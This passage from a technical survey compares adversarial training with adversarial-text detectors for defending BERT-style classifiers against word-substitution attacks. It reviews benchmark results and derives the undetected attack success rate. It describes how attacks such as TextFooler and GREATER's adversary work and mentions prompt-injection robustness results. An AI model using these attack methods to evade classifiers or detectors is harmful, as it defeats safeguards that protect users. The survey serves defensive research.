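PGD trains only on the point where the search ends, whereas *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) trains on every point along the path. At each step it also records how the weights should change to reduce the loss at that point, and after the last step it applies the average of these changes. The network therefore learns from several perturbed versions of each text with almost no extra computation.

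Zhu, Cheng and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve performance on ordinary texts, and it raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4. They also argue that their adversary is "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no choice of words can. This holds only if the search can move embeddings far enough to reach those of other words, which a small ε may prevent.

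*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares all 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, measuring the distance between two tokens as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. According to Li and colleagues, ε is usually very small, for example 0.01. A perturbation of that total size cannot move any coordinate by more than 0.01. If the tokens in full-sized BERT are similarly spaced, the search never reaches another token, let alone a synonym. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped perturbed embeddings back to the nearest token and found that the nearest tokens stayed the same, although the perturbations had substantially changed the embeddings.

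A classifier can therefore resist every perturbation within the limit and still change its label when an attacker swaps a whole word. Training on small perturbations with FreeLB still improves accuracy under attack, perhaps because a classifier that reacts less sharply to small changes also reacts less sharply to larger ones. However, this effect is not guaranteed to extend to changes as large as a word swap.

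FreeLB++, which Li and colleagues introduced along with their 2021 benchmark, removes the limit, so the number of steps determines how far the search can go. On AG News, raising the limit, ε, from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2% for PGD and from 30.5% to 45.8% for FreeLB. Removing the limit gave the same results as setting it to 1. Accuracy under attack also rose with more steps, peaking at 10 for PGD and 30 for FreeLB. Li and colleagues suggest it then falls because the perturbed examples no longer resemble the originals.

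### The 2021 benchmark

The accuracies that ASCC and DNE achieved in their own papers come from different networks and attacks, so they cannot rank the methods. Li and colleagues put eleven defences on the same BERT classifier and ran the attacks on each defended model, with the same rules for every attack:

- The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in AG News texts and 10% in IMDB reviews, which is about 13 and 21 words in a text of average length.
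- Each word had at most 50 candidate replacements.
- The altered text had to have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, according to the Universal Sentence Encoder.
- The attacker could make at most 50 queries per word of the text.

The defenders also had no access to the attacker's synonym lists and had to build their own from different embeddings. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for the methods described above. "Added adversarial texts" means ordinary training on a set that includes texts from a known attack.

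| Training method | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Added adversarial texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
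| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ has the best result in three of the four attack columns. In the fourth, BERT-Attack on AG News, it did slightly worse than the original FreeLB. The best result there was 49.5%, from RanMASK, a defence that averages predictions over randomly masked copies of the text. TextFooler still succeeded against FreeLB++ 46.0% of the time on AG News and 51.0% on IMDB. Longer texts are harder to defend because the attacker has more words to change.

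The hull methods did much worse here than in their own papers, partly because their synonym lists differed from the attacker's. When Li and colleagues gave the defenders the attacker's lists, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. Covering the space between synonyms works well if the attacker picks from the same synonyms, but real attackers can use any dictionary.

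The team that ran the comparison also invented FreeLB++, the winning method, which is one reason to be cautious about it. They took the other defences' settings from the original papers, but chose FreeLB++'s number of steps using separate development data. That choice had a large effect, so some of the other methods might also have improved with more tuning.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A newer benchmark, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), found much smaller gains from perturbing embeddings. Wang and Lin tested classifiers on six datasets against TextFooler and another attack, TextBugger, both at their default settings. On the single sentences of SST-2, PGD training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 8.7%. For DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, accuracy rose only from 8.6% to 8.7%.

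These results are compatible with the earlier ones on FreeLB++, a method Wang and Lin did not test. Their PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT (another method that perturbs embeddings) took five steps of length 0.03, so the search ended close to the original embeddings even though the formal limit was 1. They also did not apply the 2021 benchmark's caps on the attacker. The comparison shows that these methods, at their usual settings, offer little protection for short texts.

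The best methods in Wang and Lin's tests, TTSO and their own variant TTSO++, adjust the classifier's confidence during training instead of searching for adversarial inputs. This matters because badly calibrated confidence can make a model look more robust than it is. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* also avoids the search. It calculates an upper bound Mᵢⱼ on how sensitive output i is to input j, and adds the sum of these bounds to the loss. An input change δ can then move output i by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. If this limit is too small for any combination of listed synonyms to change the label, the prediction is certified as safe. The method reached a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, but the paper applies it to LSTMs, convolutional networks and state space models, not to BERT.

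*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returns to training on real altered texts. Its method, GREATER, protects a classifier that decides whether a person or a language model wrote a text. An attacker wants the classifier to label machine-written text as human. The paper calls this classifier a "detector", but this report calls it the victim model because it looks for machine authorship, not tampering.

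GREATER trains this classifier together with an adversary that combines gradient steps and word swaps. The adversary cannot see inside the classifier, so it works with a substitute model:

1. A small scoring network picks out the most important tokens.
2. The adversary moves their embeddings one gradient step in the direction that most changes the substitute model's prediction.
3. It converts the perturbed embeddings back into real candidate tokens and keeps those that are the same part of speech as the original.
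4. It swaps tokens one at a time until the classifier's label changes, then undoes every swap that turns out to be unnecessary.

The classifier trains on both the original text and the version with substituted words. The adversary's scoring network also updates at every training step, so the attacks become harder to resist as the classifier improves. The table gives attack success rates against classifiers built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT.

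| Attack | Ordinary training | TAVAT | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 61.5% | 62.7% | 5.9% |
| TextFooler | 72.3% | 94.0% | 6.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.5% | 93.8% | 5.7% |
| GREATER's own adversary | 96.6% | 85.0% | 46.1% |

TAVAT made the classifier more vulnerable to the three standard attacks, which is further evidence that perturbing embeddings does not reliably protect against word swaps. GREATER did far better, but the lowest attack success rates, around 6%, were for attacks weaker than the one it trained on. GREATER's own adversary still succeeded on almost half the texts, even though the classifier was trained against it throughout. The low rates therefore reflect the age of the standard attacks more than how well the classifier would resist a stronger attacker.

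There is less evidence on classifiers built from large language models. Wang and Lin left out Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B because both were less accurate than BERT on unaltered texts in preliminary tests. The closest result is on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that a language model will read. In *SecPO* (2026), six versions of embedding-based adversarial training left Llama-3.1-8B with attack success rates of 2.2% to 7.0%, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of written attacks. This agrees with the results on smaller models, but injected instructions are very different from synonyms. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns against drawing broad conclusions from a few model sizes and a fixed amount of computing power, because more computation by the attacker or the defender could drastically change the attack success rate.

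### The effect on clean accuracy

Making an image classifier more robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues cite losses of up to 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another. Text classifiers generally lose much less, and some improve. In the 2021 benchmark, FreeLB++ raised accuracy on unaltered text by 0.6 percentage points on AG News and 1.1 on IMDB, while ASCC lowered it by 2.2 and 4.3.

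A larger search region is one cause of such losses. When Zhou and colleagues gave more weight to synonyms of synonyms in DNE, accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 68.2% to 76.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.8%. A synonym of a synonym may not mean the same thing as the original word, so the classifier learns to ignore some differences that matter.

Training texts with the wrong label can do more damage. Yoo and Qi compared A2T with a variant that takes its replacement words from BERT's predictions instead of synonym embeddings. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's clean accuracy was 90.3% with ordinary training, 90.2% with A2T and 87.9% with the variant. BERT's predictions can include antonyms, and training on them teaches the classifier to give the old label to a sentence with a new meaning.

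Adversarial training can also make models that score texts, rather than label them, more robust without making them perform worse at their task. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports this for search models and for reward models, which rate a language model's answers. Stronger training on word swaps made all of these models harder to attack with swaps.

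Adversarial training is riskier when labelled texts are scarce. In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) trained classifiers of machine-written text on small samples. On the RAID dataset, with the smallest sample size (32), the adversarial training method GREATER had a clean accuracy of 53.9%, little better than guessing, while ordinary training of the same RoBERTa model reached 72.1%. With a sample size of 256, they were almost equal, at 90.4% and 90.6%. The paper proposes REACT, which trains on a language model's rewrites instead of word swaps. It gives the rewrites less weight in the loss so that they do not overwhelm the few original texts, and adds a second loss that controls how close each text and its rewrite are in the network's representation. REACT reached 79.3% with the smallest sample and 92.4% with the largest.

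## Scoring both defences by the same success rate

Both defences can be scored by how often an attacker gets the hostile film review counted as praise. On the first website, the attack succeeds if the adversarially trained classifier labels the review "positive". On the second, it succeeds if the original classifier labels the review "positive" and the detector fails to flag it.

For the trained classifier, this count is the ordinary attack success rate s. For the second website, the count has to leave out the successful attacks that the detector flags. What remains is the undetected success rate:

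u = P(wrong label and no alarm) = P(wrong label) × P(no alarm | wrong label) = s × (1 − r).

Here r is the detector's recall on texts whose label the attack has changed, and 1 − r is its miss rate. In the invented test of 1,000 film reviews, the attack flipped 690 of 920 labels (75%). The detector flagged 552 of those 690 texts and missed 138 (20%). The undetected errors are therefore 15% of the 920, which matches the formula's 75% × 20%.

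The step in the middle is the chain rule of probability. It doesn't require the two events to be independent, but it does require r to come from successful attacks on the same classifier that s describes. This matters when a website puts a detector on top of an adversarially trained classifier. The formula becomes

u = s_T × (1 − r_T),

where both numbers belong to the trained classifier. Taking the recall from a test on the undefended classifier would be a guess. The attacks that still work after adversarial training may need more word changes, which would make them easier to detect. On the other hand, Yoo and Qi found that adversarial training moves the network's vectors for altered texts closer to those for the originals, which could hide the displacement that some detectors look for.

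The formula also assumes that the attacker stops as soon as the label flips. If the attacker can also test texts against the detector, researchers have to measure u by attacking the complete system, as Raina and Gales did.

### Conditions that both tests must share

**Texts and denominators.** Both defences should face the same test texts, and both rates should use correctly classified texts as the denominator. Accuracy under attack counts all texts, so researchers have to convert it first:

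s = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy).

Even this conversion can be slightly off. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but attacked only 1,000 randomly chosen texts. For FreeLB++ under TextFooler on AG News, the conversion gives 45.8%, while they report 46.0%.

The success rate also has to be reported with clean accuracy, because it counts only texts that were classified correctly before the attack and can therefore hide a poor classifier. Zhou and colleagues compared their method, DNE, with interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains a classifier using bounds on the effect of all listed substitutions. When PWWS attacked LSTM classifiers on IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.2% for IBP and from 88.2% to 82.3% for DNE. The attack had a lower success rate against IBP (6.0%) than against DNE (6.7%), yet DNE labelled ten percentage points more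 of the attacked reviews correctly.

**Attack constraints.** The same attack can vary widely in strength between tests. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, TextFooler had a 79.6% success rate against an undefended BERT classifier on AG News. The accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for the same attack, dataset and type of classifier imply a success rate of only 35.4%. A defence that let through 40% of attacks would therefore look useful against the first baseline but harmful against the second.

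Loose constraints also affect the two defences differently. If the attacker may replace more words or use worse synonyms, a trained classifier will make more errors, but a detector will have more evidence. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined 4,140 PWWS texts from the AG News part of Yoo and colleagues' detector benchmark and found that only 20.2% of the 26,600 replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the text. When a replacement changes the meaning, the original label may no longer be right. A trained classifier that gives a new label is still scored as wrong, whereas a detector gets credit for flagging the text.

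The attacker should also see the same kind of output from both systems. SAFER, another defence in the 2021 benchmark, combines predictions for many copies of a text, each with some words replaced by random synonyms. When SAFER averaged the classifier's raw scores, TextFooler succeeded on 66.1% of AG News texts. When it counted one vote per copy, the rate fell to 17.6%, with no change in clean accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack's reliance on gradual changes in the scores. Votes from lightly altered copies are often almost unanimous, so the attacker rarely sees any progress after a single word swap.

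An attack that runs out of queries counts as a failure, so a small query budget makes any defence look better. It can also change which attack is strongest. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a genetic attack reduced an undefended LSTM's accuracy on IMDB to zero. Li and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that genetic and similar attacks performed poorly within their limit of 50 queries per word, so they left those attacks out of their benchmark.

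Tests of adversarially trained classifiers count every failed attack in the defence's favour, but most detector tests discard failed attacks. Tuck and Verma, for example, kept only altered texts that had fooled the victim model. The formula needs recall measured this way, but it also needs s, the share of attacks that flip the label, which such a test leaves out. With 90% recall, the undetected success rate is 9% if the attack flips 90% of labels and 2% if it flips 20%.

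Raina and Gales appear to have included failed attacks when testing the detector. They paired the test texts with altered versions, although their substitution attacks changed only 52% to 77% of the correct labels, depending on the dataset. Recall in such a test partly measures how well the detector finds altered texts that left the label unchanged, so it can't be used in the formula without adjustment.

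**The false alarm budget.** Since recall rises with the false alarm rate f, a fair test fixes f in advance, sets the threshold on separate unaltered texts, and only then measures recall. Many papers report F1 instead. When half the test texts are adversarial, a little algebra recovers the missing number:

F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r + f), so f = 2r ÷ F1 − 1 − r.

A detector that flags every text has r = f = 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Raina and Gales chose the threshold with the best F1 for each detector, so no detector in their comparison could score much lower than that. One detector, which flags texts to which a language model assigns low probability, scored between 0.67 and 0.69 on all five datasets, hardly better than flagging every text.

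The same formula can be applied to the results in *VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023). The paper's detector, also called VoteTRANS, replaces each word in turn with the substitutes that an attack would try. The victim model, and optionally a second classifier, then labels each version. If the majority label for any word's substitutes differs from the label of the submitted text, VoteTRANS flags the text. The table gives results for attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate because the FGWS and WDR figures are averages over 30 training samples.

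| Test and detector | Recall | F1 | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, IMDB: FGWS | 82.7% | 89.5% | 2% |
| PWWS, IMDB: WDR | 94.2% | 92.1% | 10% |
| PWWS, IMDB: VoteTRANS | 98.4% | 96.9% | 5% |
| BAE, short film reviews: FGWS | 18.5% | 29.4% | 7% |
| BAE, short film reviews: WDR | 82.2% | 68.5% | 58% |
| BAE, short film reviews: VoteTRANS | 80.8% | 79.1% | 23% |

On IMDB, WDR's recall was 11.5 points higher than FGWS's, but it raised about five times as many false alarms. On the short reviews, WDR and VoteTRANS had almost the same recall, but WDR flagged more than half of the unaltered texts. It had been trained on attacked IMDB reviews, not on the short ones. A recall of 82% would give a respectable result in the formula for u, but few websites could use a detector that flags most of their ordinary users' texts.

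### A worked example

Suppose the two websites have run matched tests, with these results:

- The second website's original classifier has a clean accuracy of 95%, and the attack succeeds on 90% of the texts it classifies correctly.
- Its detector has a recall of 92% on successful attacks and a false alarm rate of 5%.
- The first website's trained classifier has a clean accuracy of 94%, and the attack succeeds 46% of the time.

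The numbers are invented, although 46% is also TextFooler's success rate against FreeLB++ on AG News. With the detector, the attack succeeds undetected 90% × 8% = 7.2% of the time, less than a sixth of its 46% success rate against the adversarially trained classifier. The two rates would be equal if the detector's recall fell to 49%.

Adding the detector to the trained classifier would reduce undetected success to 46% × 8% = 3.7% if recall stayed at 92%. If recall fell below 84%, the combination would let through more attacks than the detector does on the original classifier.

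These rates ignore ordinary users, whose texts the detector sometimes flags by mistake. Including them requires a rule for what counts as an error. One rule counts an error each time the detector flags an ordinary text that the classifier labelled correctly, and no error when it stops an attack. This rule suits a website where attackers write their own fake reviews, because rejecting a fake review harms nobody.

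Out of 10,000 unaltered texts, the original classifier would mislabel 500. The detector would flag 5% of the other 9,500, adding 475 errors for a total of 975. The trained classifier would make 600 errors.

Suppose an attacker tries to alter 10,000 texts, 500 of which the original classifier would have mislabelled anyway. The attack flips the labels of 8,550 of the other 9,500, and the detector misses 684 of these, so the total with the detector is 1,184 errors. The trained classifier would have mislabelled 600 texts anyway, and the attack flips 46% of the other 9,400 labels, or 4,324, for a total of 4,924 errors.

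If a share p of all texts comes under attack, the two systems make equally many errors when

975(1 − p) + 1,184p = 600(1 − p) + 4,924p,

which gives p = 375 ÷ 4,115, or about 9%. Below that share, adversarial training causes fewer errors. Above it, the detector does.

| Share of texts attacked | Original classifier and detector, stopped attacks harmless | Original classifier and detector, every flagged text an error | Trained classifier |
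|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 975 | 975 | 600 |
| 1% | 977 | 1,056 | 643 |
| 10% | 996 | 1,783 | 1,032 |
| 50% | 1,080 | 5,013 | 2,762 |
| 100% | 1,184 | 9,050 | 4,924 |

*Errors per 10,000 texts.*

The crossing point depends heavily on the false alarm rate. At a rate of 10%, it would move from 9% to 19%. At 1%, with the same recall, the detector would make fewer errors whatever the share of attacks, because its 95 false alarms would be slightly fewer than the 100 additional mistakes that the trained classifier makes on ordinary texts. The weight given to a false alarm matters just as much. If a moderator can clear a flagged review quickly, so that a false alarm does less than about a fifth of the harm of a wrong label, the detector again does less harm at every share of attacks, not counting the moderator's wages.

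Some services must label every text they receive, so flagging a text is as bad as mislabelling it. For instance, if someone tampers with another person's message on its way to a classifier, blocking the message harms the person who wrote it. All 8,550 successful attacks then count as errors, whether or not the detector flags them, and the total for 10,000 attacked texts rises to at least 9,050. Adversarial training makes fewer errors than detection in this case, whatever share of texts is attacked.

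A plain detector can't correct a label, so a successful attack still counts as an error under this rule even when the detector catches it. Even a detector that caught every successful attack and raised no false alarms would therefore score worse than the trained classifier once more than about 2% of texts were attacked. Below that share it would score better, because the original classifier makes 100 fewer mistakes than the trained one on 10,000 ordinary texts. The rule is reasonable for a service that must always answer.

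**When the detector restores labels.** Detectors that return a restored label allow the most direct comparison. Wang and colleagues write the output of such a system as

final label = the classifier's label if D(x) = 0, and E(x) if D(x) = 1,

where D is the detector and E is the component that corrects the label. Every text now gets an answer, so the accuracy under attack of the whole system means the same as a trained classifier's. Somewhat confusingly, they call this figure "detection accuracy".

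For BERT, the RS&V detector's average accuracies under five attacks convert to attack success rates of 3.7% on IMDB and 8.3% on Yahoo! Answers. These attacks targeted the classifier without RS&V, whereas researchers usually attack an adversarially trained classifier directly, so the comparison still favours the detector.

When there are only two labels, reversing the label always restores the correct one after a successful attack, but it always introduces an error after a false alarm on a correctly classified text. This is very close to the rule under which stopped attacks are harmless, so the 9% crossing point also applies roughly to a film-review website that reverses the label of every flagged review.

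Of the 9,500 correctly classified texts in the example, 950 keep their correct label despite the attack. If a detector flags these texts merely because they look altered, reversing their labels introduces errors that the attack itself failed to cause. RS&V avoids part of this problem because it flags a text only when its own vote disagrees with the classifier.

Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, as in the invented test of film reviews. If 100 of 10,000 incoming texts (1%) are adversarial, the detector in this example flags 92 of them and 495 of the 9,900 unaltered texts. Precision is about 16%, so a moderator would clear about five unaltered texts for every attack found. Automatically rejecting flagged texts would be hard to justify at that precision, even though the undetected success rate is still 7.2%.

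### Detection accuracy beside accuracy under attack

A results table in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (Huber, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) shows what can go wrong without a common measure. The paper's detector uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Here the players are words, and each word's value is a weighted average of how much the classifier's output changes when the word is added to different subsets of the other words.

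The victim model was an LSTM that read texts in both directions and saw at most 100 words of each. Huber and colleagues attacked it with PWWS, calculated approximate Shapley values for the original and adversarial texts, and trained several simple models to tell them apart. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, with equal numbers of original and adversarial texts overall. Their table then lists the detectors alongside other defences:

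| Method | AG News | IMDB | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley detector, neural network | 0.90 | 0.96 | Texts correctly sorted into altered and unaltered |
| Shapley detector, random forest | 0.91 | 0.87 | Texts correctly sorted into altered and unaltered |
| DNE | 0.91 | 0.82 | Attacked texts given the right topic or sentiment |
| SEM | 0.76 | 0.85 | Attacked texts given the right topic or sentiment |
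| ASCC | – | 0.77 | Attacked texts given the right topic or sentiment |

All of these figures are labelled "accuracy", and the last column is not in the original. DNE and ASCC are forms of adversarial training. SEM, the subject of *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019), instead places a synonym encoder before the network's input layer. Huber and colleagues conclude from these figures that their detector outperforms every other existing defence they know of. They put its lead on IMDB at 11 percentage points and say that only DNE matches it on AG News.

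The two kinds of accuracy have different baselines. A detector that guesses scores 0.50 on a balanced test set, while an undefended classifier under attack may score close to zero. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PWWS reduced an ordinary LSTM's accuracy to 0.2% on IMDB and 46.2% on AG News.

The detector's figures can be partly converted. On a balanced test set, detection accuracy a is the average of the recall and the share of unaltered texts that pass, so

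a = (r + 1 − f) ÷ 2, and therefore (1 − r) + f = 2(1 − a).

The miss rate and the false alarm rate must add up to 8% for the best detector on IMDB and 18% for the best one on AG News. The paper does not report the two rates separately. It also omits the success rate of PWWS against its LSTM, but the rates against the undefended LSTM tested by Zhou and colleagues, 99.8% on IMDB and 50.1% on AG News, can be used instead.

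| | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Best detection accuracy | 91% | 96% |
| Miss rate plus false alarm rate | 18% | 8% |
| Undetected success if the two are equal | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Possible range of undetected success | 0–9.0% | 0–8.0% |
| Attack success against DNE | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| Clean accuracy lost with DNE | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |

The two defences no longer tie on AG News when scored by the same success rate. If the detector's errors divide equally between missed attacks and false alarms, about four times as many attacks succeed undetected as succeed against DNE, and the detector also flags 9% of unaltered articles. To match DNE's 1.1% success rate at the same overall accuracy, the detector could miss no more than 2.2% of attacks, and its false alarm rate would rise to about 16%.

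On IMDB, the detector may well let fewer attacks through, but the scores of 0.96 and 0.82 make its lead look much clearer than it is. If its error rates on attacked and ordinary reviews were equal, it would wrongly flag 4% of ordinary reviews. If stopped attacks counted as harmless, DNE would still make fewer errors overall until about a third of all reviews were attacked. If every flagged review counted as an error, DNE would be ahead whatever share of reviews was attacked.

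These conversions can't remove the other differences between the tests. The comparison favours the Shapley detector because it only had to recognise texts made to fool an unprotected LSTM, while Zhou and colleagues attacked the classifier that DNE had trained. But Li and colleagues point out that the original tests of DNE made it look stronger by giving the defender the attacker's synonym list. The attacker also had far fewer words to change against the LSTM, which was limited to 100 words, than in the DNE tests, which used full IMDB reviews averaging 255 words.

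The same table also compares the Shapley detector with FGWS. This comparison is sounder because both are detectors, both were tested against PWWS attacks on bidirectional LSTMs, and both have F1 scores. The Shapley detector scored 0.96 on IMDB and 0.77 on SST-2, while FGWS scored 0.77 and 0.63. Huber and colleagues call for standard benchmarks to make defences easier to compare.

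## Studies that tested both defences side by side

Huber and colleagues' table compared a detector's accuracy with the accuracy of classifiers under attack, which are different quantities. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by measuring the undetected success rate or by giving every flagged text a restored label. Even then, the comparison is fair only if they rerun the attack against each defence.

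### An attack that must also evade the detector

Nguyen-Son and colleagues compared their detector, VoteTRANS, only with two other detectors, FGWS and WDR. They did not test an adversarially trained classifier in the paper or its appendices. However, one short experiment used a measure that suits both defences. The team ran PWWS against a convolutional network (CNN) and counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the text and the detector missed it. This gives the undetected success rate directly, without calculating it from recall.

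| System under attack | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CNN alone | 88.8% | 100.0% |
| CNN with WDR | 5.2% | 16.4% |
| CNN with VoteTRANS | 0.4% | 4.3% |

The closest figures for adversarial training are for DNE. PWWS succeeded against it on 1.1% of AG News articles and 6.7% of IMDB reviews. VoteTRANS did slightly better on both datasets against an attack that was at least as strong. Without a defence, PWWS succeeded on 88.8% of AG News articles against the CNN in the VoteTRANS tests, compared with 50.1% against the LSTM in the DNE tests.

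This lead comes with false alarms. VoteTRANS's recall and F1 for the same CNN imply that it flags about 6% of unaltered AG News articles and 8% of unaltered IMDB reviews, whereas DNE lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points. In the paper's main tests, VoteTRANS also used predictions from RoBERTa, a much stronger classifier than the CNN. Without them, its recall on AG News fell from 99.2% to 94.8%. An operator able to run RoBERTa could use it to label the texts, so a fair test would apply adversarial training to a classifier of the same quality.

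The IMDB results also show that recall can overstate how well a detector protects against attacks. VoteTRANS had a recall of 98.8% on ordinary PWWS texts and WDR had 90.0%, which would put their undetected success rates at 1.2% and 10%. When the attack also had to evade the detectors, the rates were 4.3% and 16.4%. On AG News, the measured rates were slightly below the calculated ones, probably because of chance differences between the test samples, since an attacker who keeps searching until a text escapes the detector should not do worse than one who stops earlier.

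Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) argue against adversarial training without testing it. In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, they propose a detector that masks words, uses a language model to fill the gaps and looks for a change in the classifier's behaviour. Like Raina and Gales, they prefer detectors because these require no retraining. They add that a detector leaves the victim model's performance unaffected and remains usable when the model changes. They tested 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, but compared their detector with only two other detectors. A detector also does affect performance once the system acts on its false alarms.

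### Giving a detector an accuracy

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, put detectors and more robust classifiers in one table by making every system return a label. Their own system, TextShield, works as follows:

1. The classifier labels the submitted text.
2. TextShield calculates the saliency of each word, which measures how strongly the classifier's confidence in that label responds to a small change in the word's embedding. It does this in four different ways, passes each set of values to a small LSTM and combines the four outputs into one verdict.
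3. If the verdict is "adversarial", a corrector replaces the most salient words with their most frequent synonyms.
4. The classifier labels the corrected text, and this becomes the final answer.

The corrector replaces every word whose saliency R is above

β(R_max − R_min) + R_min,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest saliency in the text and β is a setting between 0 and 1. It assumes that an attacker will have changed the words that matter most to the wrong label.

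Shen and colleagues also treated FGWS and WDR as pure detectors and attached TextShield's corrector to them, so the reported accuracies are for hybrids rather than for either method as originally proposed. FGWS already has its own method of rewording a text, which can restore the label. Replacing this method with TextShield's corrector probably helped FGWS. When Shen and colleagues changed TextShield's corrector to replace rare words, as FGWS does, accuracy under attack fell by 7.3 to 10.6 percentage points.

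The table gives some of their results for BERT. ASCC is the form of adversarial training that searches the space between synonyms, and SEM places a synonym encoder before the network.

| Defence | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 28.0% | 94.6% | 45.5% | 9.6% |
| FGWS with corrector | 88.7% | 79.0% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
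| WDR with corrector | 88.5% | 81.5% | 93.0% | 83.5% | 52.4% |
| ASCC | 88.2% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 87.6% | 60.2% |
| SEM | 89.5% | 85.5% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 59.6% |
| TextShield | 88.3% | 86.5% | 94.0% | 89.5% | 63.0% |

TextShield has the highest score in all three attack columns, while ASCC beats both older detectors. The scoring rule is sound, because every number in a column is the share of texts that end up with the right label. Shen and colleagues checked a sample of 200 adversarial texts by hand and found that the original label was still correct for 93.0% to 96.4% of them, depending on the attack. Wrong reference labels should therefore have little effect on the scores.

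False alarms can reduce accuracy on unaltered text when a system acts on them. TextShield lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews by 4.0 percentage points, almost as much as ASCC did. On AG News, the drop was only 0.6 points with TextShield, compared with 4.5 with ASCC.

The comparison in the BERT-Attack column is less fair than those in the other columns. For the TextFooler tests, Shen and colleagues left TextFooler texts out of the detector's training data. For BERT-Attack, they trained the detector on texts from the same attack, an advantage ASCC did not have. TextShield leads ASCC by 2.8 points on BERT-Attack, which could be due to chance if that test used 1,000 texts, as the others did.

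### Why ASCC scores 60.2% in one test and 32.7% in another

In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues also tested ASCC with BERT on AG News under BERT-Attack and measured an accuracy of 32.7%, compared with the 60.2% that Shen and colleagues reported. The results for undefended BERT rule out the simplest explanation for the gap, that Shen and colleagues used a weaker attack.

| | TextShield tests | 2021 benchmark |
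|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under BERT-Attack, no defence | 9.6% | 27.2% |
| Accuracy under BERT-Attack, ASCC | 60.2% | 32.7% |
| Attack success rate, no defence | 90% | 71% |
| Attack success rate, ASCC | 33% | 65% |

BERT-Attack did more damage to the undefended classifier in Shen and colleagues' TextShield tests than in Li and colleagues' tests, but much less to ASCC. The most likely reason is that only Li and colleagues attacked ASCC directly, running each attack against each defended model. Shen and colleagues describe generating 1,000 adversarial texts for each combination of classifier, attack and dataset, then evaluating the classifier on them "with or without defense methods". They do not mention rerunning the attack for each defence.

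If the researchers did use one fixed set of adversarial texts, those texts were built to push undefended BERT just across its decision boundary. ASCC changes the classifier's weights, which moves the boundary, so the classifier would get many of those texts right even though no attacker had tried to fool ASCC.

TextShield's own scores also suggest that it was tested on a fixed set of attacked reviews. With BERT on IMDB, its accuracy was 88.3% on unaltered reviews and 90.5% under a genetic attack. An attack on the complete system cannot raise accuracy on a given set of reviews, because it leaves alone the ones the system already gets wrong. The two scores may come from different reviews, which could explain the two-point gap, but an attack on the complete system would still have had to fail almost every time.

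The choice of synonyms may explain part of the difference, since ASCC did better in the benchmark when it used the attacker's synonym list. But it gained only 10.8 points against TextFooler, well short of the 27.5-point difference here, and BERT-Attack has no fixed list for a defence to use.

A static test also overstates how well detectors work, so correcting ASCC's score alone would not settle the ranking. At 32.7%, ASCC would be far behind WDR with the corrector, but WDR's 52.4% might also fall if the attacker could query the complete system. The table supports the narrower conclusion that detecting and correcting texts made to fool an unprotected classifier works about as well as the best methods that change how the classifier handles synonyms.

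### Both defences under a live attack

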